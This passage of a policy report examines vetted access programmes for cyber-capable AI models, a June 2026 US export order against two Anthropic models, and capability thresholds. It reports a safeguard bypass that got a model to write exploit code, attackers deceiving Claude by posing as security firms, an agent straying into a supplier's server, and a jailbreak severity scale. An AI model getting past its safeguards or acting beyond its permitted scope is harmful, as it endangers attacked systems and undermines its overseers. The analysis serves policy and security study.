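| Main checks | Identity, description of work, account security | Also evidence of testing work and staff background checks | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
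| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An established testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access programme with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic relies only on the testers' word for this, but a named company risks more by lying than an anonymous user does. Firms that want to use the programme for clients need a second approval.

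Some limits apply to everyone, including bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, though some customers are exempt from storage, and people review warnings from its automated systems. Anthropic publishes the limits on users per organisation but gives no total for the programme.

### OpenAI's programme

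OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify themselves, companies request access for a team, and users who provide more proof that they are defenders can ask for a higher tier. SecurityBrief reported that the programme began expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. OpenAI gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had further training for defensive work and refused fewer requests.

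Companies must explain on the application form how they will use the programme, and OpenAI's terms make their answers part of the contract. A company that states a false purpose therefore breaches the contract. OpenAI knows who the company is and has a clear reason to end its access, although it may learn of the lie too late.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a further division into Blue and Red tiers in August. The most capable version, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. Shao's (2026) *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* reports that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first.

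OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set, and that it still detects misuse and blocks high-risk activity. Staying within scope would help with the water company's agent, which moved beyond its own network into a supplier's server. It would not help if a dishonest user had included the supplier's server in the scope.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

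The best public evidence on what defenders do with these models comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on a dashboard dated 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
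| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may not be real.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a fingerprint of each flaw, so that outsiders can verify the details later without seeing them early. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed its 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Of the rest, 1,654 were duplicates, 419 had been withdrawn and 193 had yet to be reported by Anthropic. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while the number of candidate flaws rose by almost 12,000.

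The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's count of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent were real flaws, but that figure covers only the sixth of candidates that outside firms checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or published, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and nine awaited a verdict. Curl is a single, heavily examined project,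 so other projects may well have more serious flaws left to find.

The ledger is weak evidence about vetted access, because most of these maintainers received reports and not the model. It also omits fixes that Microsoft or Cisco make in their own products. But it does show that finding flaws faster helps little when nobody has time to check and repair them. Anthropic identified this bottleneck in May, and in October it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

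### Who misses out

Even a skilled freelance tester cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to check that a business is real, but they favour people who already have a business.

Researchers abroad face a harder obstacle, because they cannot change their country's laws. In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and whether anyone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Some foreign defenders do get access. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity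 agency had received access.

The best reply to the complaint about exclusion is that when a vetted company fixes a flaw in a common library, every small firm that installs the update is safer. But nobody outside the water company will find the flaws in its own pump code, so it needs access itself or a vetted firm that it can afford to hire. It also has to arrange this before an attack, because even a two-day review is slow for a company dealing with an intruder. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in.

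### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

A vetted user can lose a password or start working for attackers. Anthropic therefore requires Red Team organisations to use phishing-resistant logins and devices they control, and to run background checks on staff. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins and bar long-lived access keys. Organisations attest to these controls, so Anthropic depends partly on their honesty and competence.

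The number of users matters too. If 200 organisations in the highest tier each filled their 25 places, 5,000 people would have access. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 of them lost control of an account or misused it each year, Anthropic should expect about five such cases a year, so it cannot treat vetting as a substitute for monitoring.

Vetting also does little to predict what an honest-looking customer will do. The US faced this problem when it exempted banks from its encryption limits, and so did Italy, which knew exactly which governments were buying Hacking Team's spyware. But an identity check makes monitoring more useful, because a banned attacker cannot simply open another account under the same name. The spies who told Claude in 2025 that they worked for security firms would have needed proof to get Red Team Access, so they would probably have had to steal an account or set up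 a front company. Defense Access would have been easier to get dishonestly, since an individual needs only an identity document and a plausible description of security work.

### Who counts as a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies, which help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant may apply again after seven days. Anthropic also sells its own scanner, Claude Security, and a rival that wants to build a competing one on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval.

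Somebody has to decide who gets access, and the provider knows the model and can see how customers use it. A government could give refused applicants formal rights of appeal, but it might also favour its allies or its own agencies. Anthropic and the US government already decide together who gets access to Anthropic's highest tier, but this doesn't make the criteria more open. Competition helps a little, since a defender whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI or run an open-weight model. It would help more if both companies published how many applicants they refuse and why, and let outsiders review disputed refusals.

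### The maintainer applies

The volunteer maintainer has no employer, but can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual. Applying requires a paid plan, a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym must give Anthropic their real name.

Anthropic says that ordinary users can already look for flaws in their own source code, but that its classifiers may interrupt other security work, such as confirming that an exploit works. Defense Access also lets users check flaws, which should cover the tests that make the old version of the library fail. But writing exploits requires Red Team Access, and some tests are working exploits. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused, so the maintainer could pass all the vetting and still not get all the tests.

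Cost is another barrier. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a scan that read ten million and wrote one million would cost $120. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is free for open-source projects and gives maintainers findings instead of direct use of the model. A provider could check that a request comes from a maintainer without asking about employment, for instance by having the applicant post a code in the project's repository, which only its maintainers can do.

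Neither route gives the maintainer more time. Anthropic has created a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it pays in Claude credits, and the grants go to organisations that help maintainers. Curl received a batch of 45 reports, and if each report took two hours to check, a volunteer with three free hours a week would need 30 weeks to check that many, before making any repairs.

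## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from every foreign national. A provider that vets its users normally chooses which facts to check, but this order made the choice for Anthropic, which had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The order lasted 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

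Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with different safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

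Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

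Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

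Under US export law, a foreign person is, roughly speaking, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign persons, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The volunteer maintainer from the first section would make almost the same request. Fable identified several flaws for the Amazon researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

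David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the full abilities of Mythos, allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos.

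Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and said that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. The Reuters journalist Freifeld reported that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

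The administration and Anthropic disagree partly about what a bypass proves. The administration saw Fable's classifiers as the only barrier between the public and Mythos, so any bypass was alarming, even if the first output it produced was harmless. Anthropic thought this bypass affected requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. Who is right depends on whether the same technique could elicit something only Mythos can do, and Anthropic says it did not.

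The public evidence favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from the company or from people it showed the report to. The government has published none. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the department's own specialists did not share the alarm about Fable's original safeguards, at least by the time of those later tests.

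Officials also worried about Mythos before anyone reported a bypass. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration approved 111 organisations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This helps explain why a complaint about a filter led to a restriction on foreigners. Some observers suspected retaliation instead, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models.

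### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access this way, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed off, so for a few days only the version with fewer safeguards was in use.

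Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented a company suing over the order, lists the three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic. The company would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal.

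Anthropic had meanwhile trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. It admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding, but it did not say how many more. Some increase was hard to avoid, because the technique was a request to find and fix flaws, and a classifier that blocks it will also block people who want their own flaws fixed. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the security gain was small, because a blocked attacker could find the same flaws with several weaker models.

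### The authorities Commerce cited

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, a government notice that one company now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters for semiconductor exports to China, usually for dealings with specific buyers. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get.

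The letter cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia. Like the nuclear catch-all described earlier, it is based partly on the use and partly on the end user. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about this risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for extending the provision to every foreign person regardless of country.

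The order did not restrict American users, even though an account opened in Ohio can end up serving Chinese intelligence, as can one opened in Canada. This weakens any defense of the order that relies on that risk and on accounts being easier to pass on than machinery.

The other authority, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four House members from both parties asked, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Representative Liccardo's office, whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process required by the same section. They also asked whether it had tested competing models against the same standard. Kessler said in July that is-informed letters follow a different process, but that answers the first question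 only if such a letter can be issued without meeting the statute's requirements.

It is also unclear what the department controlled. Earlier rules had covered model weights, but the letter covered the models themselves. Controlled "technology" has to be information needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name one.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable users type requests and receive text, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers run. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would have been the easiest to justify, but it would not have reached ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

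For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers only the "release" of technology or source code, and the dispute is about that word. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

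BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of software as an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website when it enforced the opposite view against Anthropic.

The regulations also leave object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, out of the deemed-export rule. An American company can therefore give a finished program to a foreign employee in its own office, even though an engineer could, with effort, reconstruct some of the source code from it. Commerce could argue that access to Fable amounts to receiving Fable, because a rival can extract its abilities by asking enough questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese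 laboratories do it. The essay replies that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it should not make a chat session a release of the model.

That reply is a good reading of the rule but less reassuring as policy, because a laboratory can automate its questions across many accounts. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so a limit on volume would address it more directly than a ban on foreigners. The comparison also helps the argument only for people inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so for users abroad the argument depends on the cloud opinions and on the model never leaving its server.

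The essay also raises the exclusion for published software. If opening a chat window counts as receiving the model, Anthropic had given Fable to anyone who opened an account, which looks a lot like publishing it. Commerce could reply that users could not copy the model or pass it on, but that is also the best reason to think they never received it.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If so, Anthropic switched off more than it had to. But few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that reading, and Lutnick's second letter, which permitted partners to "access" Mythos, suggests he thought access needed a licence.

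Congress has considered giving BIS the power explicitly. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress) on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It was still pending in the Senate when the order ended.

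Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators think the power is missing. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors claimed only that the present law "does not explicitly address" remote access. The bill would not settle whether a model, as distinct from its weights, is a controlled item.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for the order. Most lawyers who commented after reading the letter were more sceptical. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have protected published code as speech. The sceptics seem to have the better argument under the regulations as they stood in June.

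### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. In the suit, to which Anthropic was not a party, Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows and asked the judge to set it aside.

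Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether access is an export. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended in much the same way, with the government relaxing its rules before the courts had finished.

The lack of a ruling favours the government, because companies have to take the threat of another letter seriously. Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models and set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. Asked in July what would happen if the next developer did not volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

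In August five senators asked the administration for public standards, a named decision-maker and a way to appeal. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they warn that unpredictable restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they say that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows what investors expected, which is weaker support for the warning than evidence that customers switched.

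### The November rule on rented chips

Five months after the letter, BIS dealt with remote access again, this time to hardware. US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

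According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for a chip's computing capacity. The operator must add up the capacity of linked data centres. Chip exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The licence requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, which BIS considers less dangerous.

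| | Letter of 12 June | Rule of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restricts | Every foreign person, in any country | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| What the seller must find out | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Each customer's headquarters and ownership |
| Smallest use covered | A single request | More than 12 million units of computing capacity |
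| Time to comply | 90 minutes, by phone, before the letter came | 90 days for data centres already serving such customers |
| Public comment | None | 60 days, after the rule took effect |

The rule mostly avoids the question that made the June letter doubtful. The licence applies to the chips, which are physical goods that cross a border, and renting them out matters only as their planned use. The argument is weaker when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer years after the chips arrived, because BIS then treats the change of use as a new transfer. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

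A data centre can also comply with the rule. Customers who rent computing on this scale sign contracts, and their ownership is usually on record, though a shell company can hide it. Fable, by contrast, had been available to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no reason to tell Anthropic their citizenship. The threshold would not work for hacking, however, because training a large model takes a great deal of computing, while an attacker may need only a few answers from a model.

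The November rule also formally removed the Biden-era entry for model weights from the control list, so officials will need a new entry or another letter if they want to restrict another model. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested a third option, a published temporary control with technical parameters that apply to every developer.

### Nationality as a stand-in for intent

Officials feared that somebody would use the models for hacking, but the order was based on users' citizenship and residence, which Anthropic does not know. It could ask, but users could lie as easily as they could falsely claim to be security testers. It could require passports, as it now requires identity documents from applicants for Defense Access, but it would have to check Americans too in order to exclude foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises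 AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. Even with such checks, a foreign spy could use a stolen or borrowed American account.

Even with accurate checks, the order would have sorted users badly. Its terms shut out Legion's Canadian programmers, Anthropic's foreign researchers and Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. They did not bar an American ransomware gang from using Fable. Gizmodo reports that Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

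The nationality of a person or company is some evidence of whether an intelligence service could direct or compel them. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment for the same reason when it vets organisations, and Section 744.22 reflects this risk by naming countries and a type of user. But Anthropic was already trying to keep foreign adversaries out, according to Axios, so the order mainly added a ban on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

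The Commerce Department soon gave up the nationality test. The exemption of 26 June was granted by organisation and expressly included foreign employees, and none of the published terms of 30 June required Anthropic to check Fable users' citizenship. As on 9 June, Mythos was limited to a list of approved organisations, and classifiers screened the content of requests to Fable. The department now had a say in the list, and the classifiers were stricter.

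The volunteer maintainer lost access to Fable for 18 days, regardless of nationality, but could have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime. After access was restored, Fable was more likely to refuse a request to find and fix the library's flaws.

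## Thresholds based on what a model can do

US officials justified the June order by what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do, but they published no test that other developers could use to determine when their own models had reached the same level of capability. A capability threshold sets that level in advance and imposes requirements on every model above it.

The UK started by regulating uses before it turned to what models can do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a 2022 government paper which held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". ChatGPT's release later that year raised doubts about whether that was enough. In 2023 the government set up the institute that now tests the most advanced models, and Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator for the companies that develop them. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier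 Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's tests as voluntary, but more established within government than the American ones.

### Counting training compute

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, have the strictest duties. Recital 110 of the Act lists offensive hacking abilities among these risks, so the model rules cover a danger that Annex III leaves out.

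A model counts as one of the most advanced if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. By a 2024 estimate, training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its servers secure.

The US chose a threshold ten times higher. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era control on model weights, covered some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116.

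Training compute is the closest equivalent in AI law to the encryption key lengths used in export rules in the 1990s. A developer has to book the chips, so it knows before training ends whether it will pass the threshold, and the Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. A large training run would be hard to hide because the chips and electricity generate contracts and bills.

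Training compute is only loosely related to how useful a model is for hacking. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same training compute but very different safeguards. A company can also make a model much better at writing exploits with a short period of extra training that barely changes the total, or use distillation to give a smaller model much of a large model's ability. The Commission can address some of these cases by designating individual models below the threshold, based on their test results, number of users or the tools they can operate. It can also change the threshold itself. Either step requires somebody to notice the problem first.

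### A classified test of hacking ability

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bases its threshold on a model's hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking that ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners.

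The order states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for new models, but this limit applies only to the section on benchmarks and early access. Ten days later, the Commerce Department demanded a licence for two models under export law.

By their own account, the agencies met their deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying on 3 August that the framework was complete, though the White House would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White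 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that the White House told developers the programme would leave out open-weight models. The NSA can download those like anyone else, but only after their release, which is too late for a 30-day head start.

Officials were testing models before the framework existed. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names neither the models nor the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether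 benchmark scores influenced these decisions.

VandeHei also describes an intervention that needed no threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

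The practical case for secrecy is that developers could train their models on a published test, and attackers could use it as a list of promising techniques. But secrecy also makes it hard for developers to dispute the test. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, wrote on X that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label, which comes from a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Levi and colleagues note that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, but that those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

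The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. This seems a sensible way to get a second opinion without publishing the test, though it would cause some delay.

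### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI and fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), was open for comment until 15 November.

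China's draft revision of its catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export mixes technical measurements with descriptions of what a technology does. A ministry spokesperson, in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), said that most entries specify technical figures, and that the ministries will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. Two of the AI entries cover hacking abilities. They would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities.

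The word "malicious" makes a list of capabilities depend partly on purpose. The volunteer maintainer's request requires the restricted technology to find the library's flaws. It might also require the prohibited technology to write the tests, depending on whether a working exploit counts as malicious when its author wants a repair. The spokesperson also said that the controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies. If that applies to software, a generated exploit might be exportable from China even though the system that wrote it is not, which resembles the Wassenaar distinction between intrusion software and the tools around it.

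The draft catalogue is a proposal, but a registration duty took effect with the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register, even if the export had already begun. The duty covers sales abroad, licences for use abroad, and transfers of ownership or control to a foreign party. Exporters must give the recipient's identity and location, the technology's intended use and its approximate value.

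China has settled whether foreign use of a hosted model counts as an export, a question the US left open in June. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, report that using a restricted Chinese model from abroad through an app, website or programming interface does not count as an export of its technology. Installing the model on computers abroad does, though a company that uses its own foreign cloud can get an automatic licence.

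Open-source releases of AI technology would also qualify for easy treatment, such as an automatic licence, and already public technology would fall outside the rules. A Chinese company might therefore face more paperwork to install a model at one foreign customer's site than to publish its weights, even though nobody can control who uses the weights once they are public.

| | EU AI Act | US order of 2 June | China's draft |
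|---|---|---|---|
| What puts a model over the line | 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | A classified benchmark and the NSA director's decision | Technical figures and named abilities |
| Can the developer tell in advance? | Yes, for compute | Only if the government shares its assessment | Yes, where the entry gives a figure |
| What follows | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Optional early access for the government | An export ban or a licence |
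| Open-weight models | Covered | Left out | Easier licensing, or exempt if already public |

### Counting only what other tools cannot do

An absolute threshold depends on how capable a model is, while a relative threshold depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already get. The EU's compute threshold has some features of both, since it is a set number but the Commission may change it to keep up with the most advanced models.

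Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is explicitly relative. It grades each technique for getting past a model's safeguards from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
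- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak rates 0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Graders can raise that level, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

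Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have counted as serious, but one that gets the same answer from a model today scores 0.

Anthropic and the administration both compared Fable with other models in this way during the June dispute, but Anthropic considered the answers Fable had already given, while the administration considered the answers it might give next.

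A relative threshold measures how much a model adds to what attackers could already obtain. It lets developers allow help that is available elsewhere, which saves software maintainers many pointless refusals. But most attackers use less than they could obtain, so a jailbreak that gives thousands of beginners a skill any expert already has may score low and still lead to many more attacks. The danger to victims also doesn't fall with the score, since a company that never updated its copy of Log4j is as open to Log4Shell attacks as it was in 2021.

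Small gains can also add up. Suppose each new model exploits 10 per cent more flaws than the best one before it, and graders treat 10 per cent as negligible. After ten releases, the newest model exploits about 2.6 times as many flaws as the original, but no release has counted as a significant gain. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date as well as with its current rivals.

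### How well anyone can measure hacking ability

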